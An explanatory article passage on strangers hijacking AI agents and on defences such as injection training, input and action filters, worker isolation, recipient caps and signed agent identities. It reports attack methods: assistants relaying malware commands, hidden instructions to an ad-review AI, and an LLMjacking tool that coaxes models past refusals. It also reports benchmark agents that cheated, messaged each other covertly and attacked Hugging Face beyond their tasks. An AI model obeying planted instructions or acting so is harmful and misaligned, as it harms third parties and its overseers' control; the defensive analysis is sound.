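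Zalewski called this exploiting the crawlers without compromising them, since they were working as designed. The links led to a machine set up for the test, so the demonstration harmed no third party.

The article also describes a worm that spreads this way. If an infected server publishes links to 10,000 random addresses, and the crawlers that follow them infect 0.1% of the machines there, the first round adds ten infected servers. Each of those publishes its own list, so the next round adds a hundred. If nothing stopped the worm, the sixth round would add a million. Each round would take weeks because crawlers return slowly, but Zalewski thought the slowness would keep anyone from noticing.

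Victims would have struggled to find the culprit, because many crawlers kept no record of where they had found a link. Zalewski expected that the companies running crawlers would have to filter out hostile links or compensate victims. But he saw almost no way to filter the links reliably, because there were too many known flaws to recognise attacks on all of them.

A crawler was a clumsy tool for attackers because the whole attack had to fit into a single web address, and the crawler did not adjust its next request if the first one failed. An agent with the right tools can read the server's reply and try something else. Unlike a crawler, it may also be able to log in to accounts and send mail.

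### Assistants that carried malware traffic

A web address can also carry information out of an infected computer. In February 2026, Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) showed how malware could use two browsing assistants, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Copilot, as its command channel. The malware never contacts the attacker's server itself:

1. The malware collects facts about the infected computer, encrypts them and adds them to the end of a web address that the attacker controls.
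2. It opens a hidden browser window on the assistant's website and asks the assistant to summarise the page at that address.
3. The assistant requests the page, which delivers the collected facts to the attacker's server. The server answers with a page comparing breeds of cat, including each breed's "favorite Windows command".
4. The assistant repeats the command in its summary, and the malware runs it.

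In the test, the command opened the computer's calculator. Some services tried to block requests carrying obviously sensitive data, but encrypting the data got past them.

To a company's security staff, this traffic looks like an employee using a popular AI service. Attackers have long hidden command channels in services such as Gmail and Dropbox, whose providers can close the account involved. Grok and Copilot answered visitors who had not logged in, so there was no account to close.

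The method works only on a computer that the attacker has already infected. Unlike in the bookseller's case, nobody turned the assistant against its user, because the user was the malware itself. The assistants fetched pages for anyone who asked, so they resembled open mail relays more closely than hijacked agents do. Requiring a login would at least give the provider an account to suspend. This too was a demonstration that harmed no third party. Check Point Research tested the method with its own program and server and reported it to Microsoft and xAI.

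Criminals have tried a simpler version that doesn't relay traffic through an AI assistant. In November 2025 Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, described malware that disguised its command channel as requests to a language model. If its first attempt to connect failed, it tried a web address formatted like a chat model's.

### Instructions planted on the live web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measures how often websites already contain instructions for AI systems. The researchers searched about half of a large public copy of the web from October 2025 for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles that only discussed such attacks.

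A search of 1.2 billion web addresses found 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, roughly one in 87,000. Targeted searches elsewhere brought the total to about 15,300.

Website operators had planted 81% of the injections in the main sample on their own sites. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. In the full collection, around 4,000 injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to reveal whether a visitor was an AI, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. Such instructions may spoil an answer or mislead the person who asked for it, but they don't direct the agent to attack anyone else.

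Only 220 injections in the main sample came from people using a site's comments, forums or similar features, as the stranger did on the wholesaler's page. The true number is probably higher, because the search looked for the usual phrases and would have missed a comment that politely asks assistants to write to a chess club. The search also covered only a copy of the public web, which leaves out email and private documents, through which attackers can reach a chosen agent.

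Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. The models obeyed the injections in at most 8% of trials in any condition, and the highest rates came from smaller models given the page as plain text. When the text kept some of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are for crude instructions and a harmless task. HalluSquatting succeeded far more often against coding assistants.

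The web search found attempts to influence AI systems, most of which were not aimed at third parties. It cannot show whether any agent in everyday use read the instructions and obeyed them, so it provides no evidence that a third party was harmed.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published by Unit 42 in March 2026, describes more hostile cases. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. One page contained a hidden instruction for AI agents to delete their database, and another was written to make an agent buy a paid subscription. Both would have harmed the agent's owner. A third imitated a betting site and urged AI systems to recommend it as the only official one, which would have harmed the people who asked them for advice.

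In one case that could have harmed third parties, a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammers made some of the text too small to see, placed some outside the visible page and wrote some in white on a white background. They also encoded the instructions and repeated them in several languages, so that a filter that caught one version might miss another.

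An advertising company uses its reviewing system to keep scams away from the public. If the system had obeyed the scammer's instructions, the company would have shown the advertisement to shoppers who had no dealings with the system. The scammer would have used the company's authority to publish, much as the Tymshare customer used the compiler's permission to write to the billing file. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked against a live reviewing system, so the attempt has no known victims.

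Unit 42 ranked its cases by what the attacker wanted, because it had little information about which attacks succeeded. The line about deleting a database therefore received the highest rating, "critical", even though no agent may have obeyed it. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way.

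### An attack tool that looks for strangers' models

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attempt in which the attackers did not need to deceive an agent. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an AI model left open to the internet. An automated attack tool found it and sent it a complete set of instructions for breaking into other people's computers.

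The tool was an AI agent without its own model. It searched the internet for exposed AI systems, including models on private servers, company gateways to paid AI services, forgotten test systems and MCP servers. Symantec calls this theft of access to other people's models LLMjacking. Most AI software accepts requests in the same format, so one scanner can find all these targets.

Once connected, the tool would send the model instructions and a list of about 74 tools. The model would choose a tool and its inputs, another program would run it and return the result, and the model would then choose the next step. This loop could continue for up to 100,000 steps without a person approving any of them. The listed tools could search for vulnerable machines, attack several common kinds of web software, copy databases and control a botnet. The model was also meant to steal passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining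 software.

The operators expected some models to refuse. In their instructions, they described reading password files as ordinary programming work. They told the model to play a fictional companion so devoted to the operator that any refusal would be a betrayal, and they banned words such as "illegal" and "ethical" from replies containing code. In a mode they called "Skynet", the model was to keep finding and infecting new machines without asking permission.

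This theft uses the model's abilities and its owner's computing power, but the attacks don't come from the owner's network address. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack tool's own modules do the scanning, break-ins and mining against separate victims. Someone investigating a break-in would therefore trace the hostile traffic to the machine running the tool. The model's owner would pay for the computing and might have a record of the attack plans. An exposed MCP server could be worse, because a stranger may also be able to use the tools connected to it.

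The honeypot did not execute the attackers' tools, so nobody was harmed through it. A day later, a second request came from another address, this time to decode a hidden command. The command was a cryptocurrency-mining script, apparently written for servers that handle camera footage. The honeypot recorded this script but did not run it either. Symantec had caught a real attempt against third parties, but it did not show that any genuine model had followed the same instructions.

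The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen access keys, or probes for configuration files. These requests show wide interest in finding unprotected AI systems, but they don't measure how many people used this tool or how many victims it had.

None of these investigations found a confirmed case in which a stranger hijacked an ordinary owner's agent and used it to harm a third party. They could easily have missed a small attack, because the victim and the owner may both be unaware that a stranger was steering an agent. A campaign on the scale of the mail relay abuse of the 1990s would be much harder to miss, because many victims would complain and many of their complaints would lead to people running agents.

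### Attacks with no hijacked agent

Several attacks in 2026 showed what agents can do once someone or something directs them at a target. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that Google's command-line agent accepted a criminal's claim to be an authorised penetration tester, someone whom companies hire to attack their own systems. When an error interrupted the work, the agent fixed it and set up a new server to control the botnet within six minutes, according to *Ошибка 502 — и Gemini сам всё исправил* (Antipov, 2026).

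The criminal was the agent's user, so this is misuse and is not evidence of how easily a stranger could take over somebody else's Gemini CLI. The case does suggest that seizing a command server may achieve less than it used to if the operator can replace it in minutes.

Criminals have also built larger systems of their own. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a group of cooperating agents that one financially motivated attacker used to steal thousands of logins from third parties. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (November 2026) describes another such system, exploit_agent, which worked fast but left conspicuous traces. These attacks harmed third parties, but the attackers used agents they had set up for the purpose rather than hijacked ones.

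In the most elaborate case, agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to. In July OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store they installed software from. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents using the store as a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their answers.

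The agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a third party, so this attack counts as harmful, although the economic damage was minimal. The attack shows that hundreds of agents can divide up a complicated attack and keep it going for days. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents found the board later, read what was written there, and joined in, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

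A hijacker would need the same kind of cooperation from agents working for other people. The agents in the OpenAI test already had a common goal, a passing score on the benchmark, and they could communicate through a shared software store. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the test. Assistants belonging to a thousand separate owners would normally have neither a shared goal nor a shared store, so a hijacker would have to supply both.

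### Could agents take over the internet?

In September, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, responded to the Hugging Face attack by arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

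The essay argued for slowing the development of more capable AI. It warned about agents that act on their own, not about strangers hijacking ordinary assistants. But both threats would depend on whether agents can attack very many different systems and on who pays for their work.

*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. It also quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks swarms of AI agents could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by breaking into only a few widely used software suppliers.

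Recent history gives some support to Madduluri. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that one security company's faulty update in 2024 grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government offices. The affected organisations had little in common apart from that supplier. Researchers at the company Calif also used AI to help build a worm that needed to work on only one app, the messaging service WeChat, where it could take over people's accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

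Differences between systems may also protect them less than they did against older worms. Conficker began with one flaw in Windows, and Mirai mainly tried factory passwords, so machines without those weaknesses were safe. The attack tool that Symantec captured already had separate methods for several kinds of web software, and a model can choose among them after examining the target. This makes large attacks across different systems more plausible, though they would still fall far short of controlling every network. Dhamani suggested asking what "take over" would mean in practice. Mirai, for example, crippled several major services while controlling only a tiny part of the internet.

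### Who pays for the model?

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the main objection about cost. An infected camera costs a botnet operator almost nothing to run, but an AI agent needs a model and computing power. If attackers rent a commercial model, the provider can watch them and cut them off. If they run an open model, no provider can do that, but they have to pay for the computers. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," Lee told Sabin.

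Some evidence supports the first half of this argument. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on tracking attackers, said that in a number of cases malicious users had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

Lee's two options leave out theft. The operators of the tool that Symantec caught wanted to use models that somebody else was paying for. An attacker who hijacks an agent gets the same benefit, because the agent's owner pays for whatever the attacker makes it do.

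| How the attacker gets a model | Who pays | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an account with a provider | The attacker | The provider |
| Runs an open model on rented computers | The attacker | The company renting out the computers |
| Uses a stolen key to a commercial model | The owner of the key | The owner or the provider |
| Finds an exposed model on a private server | The owner of the server | The owner |
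| Hijacks somebody's agent | The agent's owner | The owner, and the provider if it runs the model |

Who pays for the computing also affects which targets are worth attacking. Suppose an agent uses $2 worth of computing to attack one target, and one attack in a hundred brings in $50. Attacks then bring in 50 cents each on average, so an attacker who pays for the computing loses an average of $1.50 per attack. If a stranger pays, the attacker keeps the 50 cents. Stolen computing can therefore make it profitable to attack small businesses and private individuals who would otherwise not be worth the expense.

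But stealing access does not remove every limit. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the most capable models need huge data centers and that few places in the world could host them. A thief with a stolen key can use such a model on the provider's own servers, but the provider can still see the requests. An exposed private server may have no provider watching it, but it will usually run a smaller model and can answer only so many requests at a time. Attackers will therefore find it hard to avoid the bill, the provider's supervision and the limits of a small model all at once.

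Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, suggested to Ortutay that agents might move to outside computers whose owners "just don't know that you're there". Symantec's discovery makes this easier to imagine, since the attackers it found were counting on owners not to notice. But people ran that attack, and their tool borrowed a model without copying it anywhere, so the discovery is not evidence that an agent can escape to another computer and keep itself running.

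Symantec also did not measure how much computing attackers steal. The amount would depend on how many of the exposed models work, how capable they are and how long each owner takes to notice. An owner who pays by the request may see a sudden bill or reach a spending limit. Someone running a model on an office computer might notice only that the computer is slow. Cost still limits how large a swarm can grow, even though the attacker may not be the one paying.

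### The size of a plausible attack

A hijacking campaign could do serious harm even if it came nowhere near controlling the internet. If an attacker had 15,000 agents, as in the invented example of a malicious project that stays online for 30 days, the damage would depend heavily on which of their resources the attacker used.

If each agent sent a fraudulent message to 40 of its owner's contacts, 600,000 people would hear from somebody they knew. If 1% fell for it, there would be 6,000 victims. Each account would send only 40 messages, far below the 5,000 a day at which Gmail's bulk-sender rules begin. Mail companies could still recognise a link that the messages shared.

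The attacker could instead use the same agents for access to their models. If each agent used $5 worth of computing before its owner noticed or a spending limit stopped it, the attacker would get $75,000 worth in total. At $2 a target, that would pay for 37,500 attacks. If one in a hundred succeeded, those 375 attacks would bring in $18,750. The owners would lose four times as much as the attacker gained, not counting any harm to the 375 victims.

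Hijacking 15,000 agents would be a poor way to flood a website with traffic. Mirai had 40 times as many infected devices at its peak, and an attacker could find many more machines among badly secured cameras and TV boxes than among agents.

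## Can agents be closed to strangers' instructions, as mail servers were?

Administrators closed the open relays with a rule that any mail server could apply in an instant. Under RFC 2505, a server accepts a message only if the recipient is local or the calling machine is on its list of authorised callers. A version for agents might look like this:

1. If an instruction comes from the owner, or from someone the owner has authorised, carry it out.
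2. Otherwise, use the text as information and do not act on any instructions in it.

The bookseller's request to compare delivery terms passes at the first step. The comment about the chess club falls under the second step, so her agent would read it and send nothing.

Software can enforce this rule wherever a stranger connects to an agent directly. An exposed control panel or tool server can require a login before it accepts a command. A chat program can check which account sent a message. That check should have stopped the researcher who took over an agent by changing her display name.

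The rule fails when the agent reads a stranger's page on its owner's behalf. A mail server gets the caller's IP address from the network before the message arrives, then makes one decision about that message. An agent receives the bookseller's request and the stranger's comment in the same context, the text the model uses to work out its next step. The software around the model can identify the comment as coming from a web page. But when the model generates a command to send an email, the software cannot determine whether the request or the comment prompted it.

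Owners also sometimes want their agents to follow a stranger's instructions. If the bookseller asks her agent to open an account with a wholesaler, and the wholesaler's page tells new customers to email a copy of their business registration, she wants the agent to send it. The model therefore has to judge which instructions belong to the task, partly from wording that the attacker controls, whereas the mail rule did not depend on wording.

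Some hijackings can happen without the agent breaking a rule against following strangers' instructions. In HalluSquatting, the owner asked for the software, but the agent fetched it from the wrong address. It seldom made this mistake when it searched the web first.

Developers therefore rely on partial defenses. They train models to ignore planted instructions, add filters that inspect what an agent reads or does, and design agents so that untrusted text cannot determine the next action.

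### Training models to resist

A developer can train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it examples that contain a user's request, a document with a planted instruction, and a correct answer that ignores that instruction. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as StruQ and SecAlign, which put the request and the document in separately marked slots so that the model learns to take instructions only from the request. Another method, Spotlighting, needs no training and instead marks or encodes the stranger's text so that the model can recognise it.

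These marks work like labels on a parcel. The model usually respects them, but nothing forces it to.

OpenAI's results show how much harder it is to defend an agent than a chatbot. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in August against GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Strangers hijack agents through indirect attacks, in which the instruction is hidden in a web page, email or file. These succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model's successor, which imply success rates of 0.01% for direct attacks and 2.87% for indirect ones.

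Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Wen and colleagues think that a model better at following instructions in its context is also better at following a stranger's, and so more vulnerable. Recent models don't fit that pattern neatly. The Decoder reported that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against the more capable Opus 5. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

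### Filters on input and actions

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that monitors the agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, describes two. An input filter, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. An action filter inspects each tool call the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones, so an attacker has to get past both filters.

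On the bookseller's computer, the input filter might catch the comment, and the action filter might catch the forty emails. Insults are easy to spot, but if the comment had asked for polite invitations to a nonexistent event, the action filter would have had to guess whether a bookseller might want to invite a chess club to something. A strict filter would also block some invitations that she did want to send.

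Attackers can study a filter and word their messages to get past it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data even though Microsoft was running a filter for such messages.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious approach accepts that some model will be fooled and limits what that model can do. CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses two models. One plans the task and can use tools. The other reads strangers' text but has no tools, and passes back only structured results that software has checked against a policy. AgentSys, the 2026 design by Wen and colleagues, develops the idea for tasks whose steps nobody can plan in advance. It would handle the bookseller's request roughly like this:

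1. The main agent reads her request and decides that it needs a delivery time, a delivery charge and a minimum order from each wholesaler.
2. It starts a worker agent for each page. Every worker has its own context and must return its answer in a fixed form, here three numbers.
3. One worker reads the page with the comment about the chess club.
4. If that worker tries to send an email, a validator checks whether the step fits the task and can refuse it.
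5. Ordinary program code checks the worker's answer and passes on only the values that have the expected form.
6. The main agent compares nine numbers and replies to the bookseller. It never sees the comment.

The comment may still cause the worker to return a wrong delivery charge, but it cannot make anyone write to the chess players unless the validator also fails.

Wen and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, or in about five cases. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate was 4.25%. Isolating the workers provided most of the protection, since the attack rate was only 2.19% when isolation was the sole defense. They also report that the design remained effective against attackers who adapted to it.

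AgentSys hardly changed the agent's usefulness. With no attack under way, it completed 64.36% of the tasks and an unprotected agent completed 63.54%, a difference of less than one task in 97. Earlier separation designs often reduced usefulness more, because many of them fixed the list of tool calls before the agent had read anything, so it could not react to what it found.

Isolation helps partly because an ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in its context and rereads it before each step. On AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls, an instruction that an unprotected agent read in the first call succeeded 60.53% of the time. The rate fell to 15.38% for the second call, 5.88% for the third and zero for the fourth. An agent that reads the instruction late also has fewer steps left to obey it, so these numbers do not measure the effect of rereading alone.

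Separation works best when the answer is a number, a date or a choice from a list. If the bookseller asks for a summary of each wholesaler's conditions, the worker has to return prose, and no simple program can check that a paragraph contains no instructions. If she asks her agent to deal with today's email, strangers' messages will determine whom it writes to and what about.

Some designs handle this by recording where each piece of data came from. CaMeL does so with capabilities, an idea related to the tokens that Hardy proposed for the compiler at Tymshare. When a web page supplies an email address, the software marks the address as coming from a stranger, and a policy can forbid the agent from writing to it. The attacker cannot remove the mark by rewording the page, so this comes closest to the mail relay rule. But the policy also applies when the bookseller asks her agent to find a wholesaler's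 address online and send an enquiry, so the software has to ask her for permission.

### How often do attacks still work?

The newest results depend heavily on who chose the attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's card. The lowest rate among rival models was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their special filters against injection.

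Such scores go out of date quickly. Opus 5's rate was 2.0% when it came out and 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

An outside test puts the leading models in a different order. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. The margin of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is about four percentage points, so the test does not clearly separate them. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits when models look vulnerable, but its figures agree with OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra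 resists injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, against which the attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases.

Attackers who can practise do much better. Gray Swan also builds Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks through repeated trials. Anthropic's card reports results for a new version of Shade that trained on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts at each. A separate browser test reused attacks that people had developed against an older model, with ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

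| Model | Coding, no injection filters | Coding, input filter on | Browser, no injection filters | Browser, both filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 0.28% | 0% |

The input filter stopped most of the coding attacks on three of the four models, but Shade still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios with the filter on. The danger also varies greatly with the kind of work. In another test, where agents operated a screen, an attacker trained on the test cases succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 2,800 attempts.

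Most of Fable 5.1's trouble in the coding test came from a different safeguard, a filter that hands requests to the older Opus 4.8 when it flags them as possible misuse of Fable 5.1 for a cyberattack. The filter handed over about 64% of the requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the filter did not select requests at random, so the ones it left to Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks.

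Anthropic considers the coding test much harsher than real life, because a real attacker does not know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. That is true of an attack on one company, but an attacker who wants to hijack thousands of copies of a popular product can buy a copy and practise on it.

Average success rates are a poor guide to that kind of attack. Suppose an attacker tries 100 wordings, of which 99 never work and one works nine times out of ten. The average success rate is only 0.9%, but the attacker will publish only the wording that works, and it may then hijack nine out of ten similar agents that read it. In August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported a similar result. A tailored attack succeeded in 60 to 80% of a small number of trials against a setup on which no attacks had succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned.

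Gray Swan's benchmark and FrontierBreach mostly count harm to the owner, such as stolen data, destroyed files and unwanted payments. An agent that refuses to delete its owner's files might still send a friendly email to a stranger, because sending email is an ordinary part of its job.

### Limits on what an agent can do to strangers

The software around an agent often cannot determine whose instruction the model is following, but, like a mail server, it can check an email's destination before sending it. Ordinary program code can therefore enforce limits on destinations, even when the model follows instructions planted in a text.

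The simplest limit is a cap on new recipients. The bookseller may write to dozens of customers a day but rarely to more than a few people for the first time, so a cap of ten new recipients a day would seldom affect her. It would also slow messages that spread from agent to agent. In the earlier example where each hijack led to two more, cutting the number of recipients from 40 to ten would lower that to 0.5, and the outbreak would die out. But the cap only delays a hijacked agent, which can still reach all 40 people if it stays hijacked for four days.

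The software could also ask the owner before the agent contacts anyone new. The bookseller would have seen the first insult, addressed to a chess player she had never met, and refused to send it. But this would not protect people the owner already knows, who are the most likely to trust a fraudulent message from her account. It would also work badly in a sales office that writes to new people all day, where staff would soon approve everything out of habit. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode now replaces requests for human approval with a filter, as wunderwuzzi points out.

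Companies often restrict which websites an agent can reach. This protects strangers from some attacks, because an agent that can connect only to three wholesalers' sites cannot search the internet for vulnerable servers. But the restriction doesn't keep out strangers' instructions. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can plant text in any wiki page, comment field or third-party widget on an approved site. The comment about the chess club was on the page of a wholesaler that the bookseller had good reason to approve.

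A list of approved sites also does little to limit what an agent sends out. If an agent can post on an approved forum, a hijacker can use it to harass the other members. The EchoLeak attack sent a company's data out through images and links that Copilot was allowed to load. Blocking posts and forms while letting the agent fetch pages would help, but the crawlers in Zalewski's experiment only fetched pages, and a malicious web address was enough to make them attack a server.

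Granting permissions for one task at a time is safer. Comparing delivery terms does not require email, so the software could have blocked access to the bookseller's mail account during the job, and the attack in the comment would have failed even if the model had followed it. But someone has to decide what each task requires. Few owners will do this for every request, and a model that does it for them has to decide before it reads anything from a stranger.

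### What comes switched on

Sendmail's new default helped close mail relays because owners only had to install the current version. Some agent products now have protective defaults too. Claude Code has started in auto mode since mid-August 2026, so its input and action filters are both on unless the user chooses another mode. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can work in the owner's browser, always runs the input filter, and users can add the action filter by turning on auto mode. OpenClaw's control panel is closed to strangers by default, but the Model Context Protocol still doesn't require a login.

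The filters in Claude Code and Cowork check for text that looks like an attack and actions that look dangerous. A cap on new recipients would protect strangers even when both checks failed.

When a provider builds a better default into a model or filter on its own servers, it can protect every agent that uses it the same day, whereas Sendmail's developers had to wait for each administrator to upgrade. But providers also keep older models in service. Fable 5.1, for example, relies on Opus 4.8.

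Software on the owner's own machine can stay out of date for much longer. Many exposed n8n servers, for example, still had a known critical flaw. A model that an owner has downloaded stays the same until the owner replaces it, and the replacement may be more vulnerable to attack. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time against Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 50.0% of the time against the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

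## Could there be a blocklist or reputation system for agents?

Most mail blocklists name IP addresses. Websites could list visiting agents the same way, but an address often identifies an agent poorly. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, points out that several users, services or even companies may share one address, and that addresses change when companies change their equipment. A list for agents could instead name accounts, cryptographic keys, products or people.

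A good entry would be expensive for an attacker to replace and would affect few innocent users. For attackers who run their own agents, the options compare like this:

| Entry on the list | What it costs an attacker to replace | Who else the entry affects |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Very little, since proxy services rent out millions | One household, or every customer of an agent service |
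| Account with an agent service | A new sign-up, and perhaps another payment card | Usually nobody |
| Signing key | Almost nothing for anyone who has a web domain | Nobody, or every customer of a service that signs with one key |
| Model | The effort of switching to another model | Possibly millions of owners |
| Agent product | The effort of switching to another product | Everyone who uses the product |
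| Owner | A false or stolen identity | Nobody, but all of the owner's agents |

Owners are the hardest to replace, but listing them requires knowing who they are.

A hijacker can replace any of these more easily than the owner can. If websites block the bookseller's account, the attacker can switch to another owner's agent, whose account has a clean record, but the bookseller still needs her own account. Blocking a hijacked agent therefore harms its owner more than the attacker. It can still protect third parties from that agent, as long as the blocklist entry doesn't also block many others.

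### One block, 999 innocent agents

Suppose a provider runs 10 million agents behind one set of IP addresses, and attackers have hijacked 10,000 of them. A website that blocks those addresses blocks 999 uncompromised agents for every hijacked one.

Few websites could do that for long. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) discusses personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which run on the company's computers and hide the individual user from the websites they visit. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare expects that agent traffic may soon exceed human browsing, though Cloudflare gives no current figure. If it does, websites could no longer block such services and tell people to visit the site themselves.

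If each agent had its own identifier, a website could block the 10,000 hijacked agents and leave the rest alone, provided it knew which ones were hijacked. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9.99 million sound agents. Its blocklist would then contain 8,000 hijacked agents and 9,990 innocent ones. To have only one innocent agent on the list for every ten hijacked ones, the website could wrongly flag no more than about one sound agent in 12,500. Individual identifiers greatly reduce the harm to innocent owners, but when hijacking is rare, even a small error rate can put many innocent agents on the list.

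Cloudflare already offers websites something close to an individual identifier. Since November 2026, its customers have been able to use a "Hashed User ID", a code for one account behind a shared agent, to act against that account without blocking the agent's other users. The main proposals in Cloudflare's post concern agents hosted by a company. Agents that run on the owner's own machine, such as OpenClaw, pose a separate problem because no company stands between them and the website.

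### How an agent signs a request

An identifier is useful only if other agents cannot copy it. Browsers and agents request web pages through a protocol called HTTP, and each request normally includes the name of the program that sent it. Any program can give a false name. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published in February 2024 as RFC 9421, lets the sender attach a signature that others cannot forge. Web Bot Auth adapts this standard for automated visitors. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft. If the bookseller's agent used it to visit a wholesaler's website, it would work like this:

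1. The company that runs the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on its own website.
2. When the agent requests the wholesaler's page, its software uses the private key to sign a few facts, including the wholesaler's domain, the time, and when the signature expires.
3. The software attaches the signature to the request, along with a list of what it covers and the web address of the public key.
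4. The wholesaler's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The server uses the public key to check that the signature matches and has not expired.
6. The server decides whether to answer, slow down or refuse the request.

The identifier is the web address of the keys, so a company can replace its keys without losing its record. DKIM does much the same for email. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key immediately. The company can remove the key from its website, but other servers may keep accepting it until they refresh their copies, which takes up to a day in an example from the August version by Meunier and Major.

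Companies began using Web Bot Auth well before it was close to becoming a standard. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025 and began accepting the signatures in July. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group that October. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, called for finished technical specifications by April 2026, but the group didn't adopt its first draft until September.

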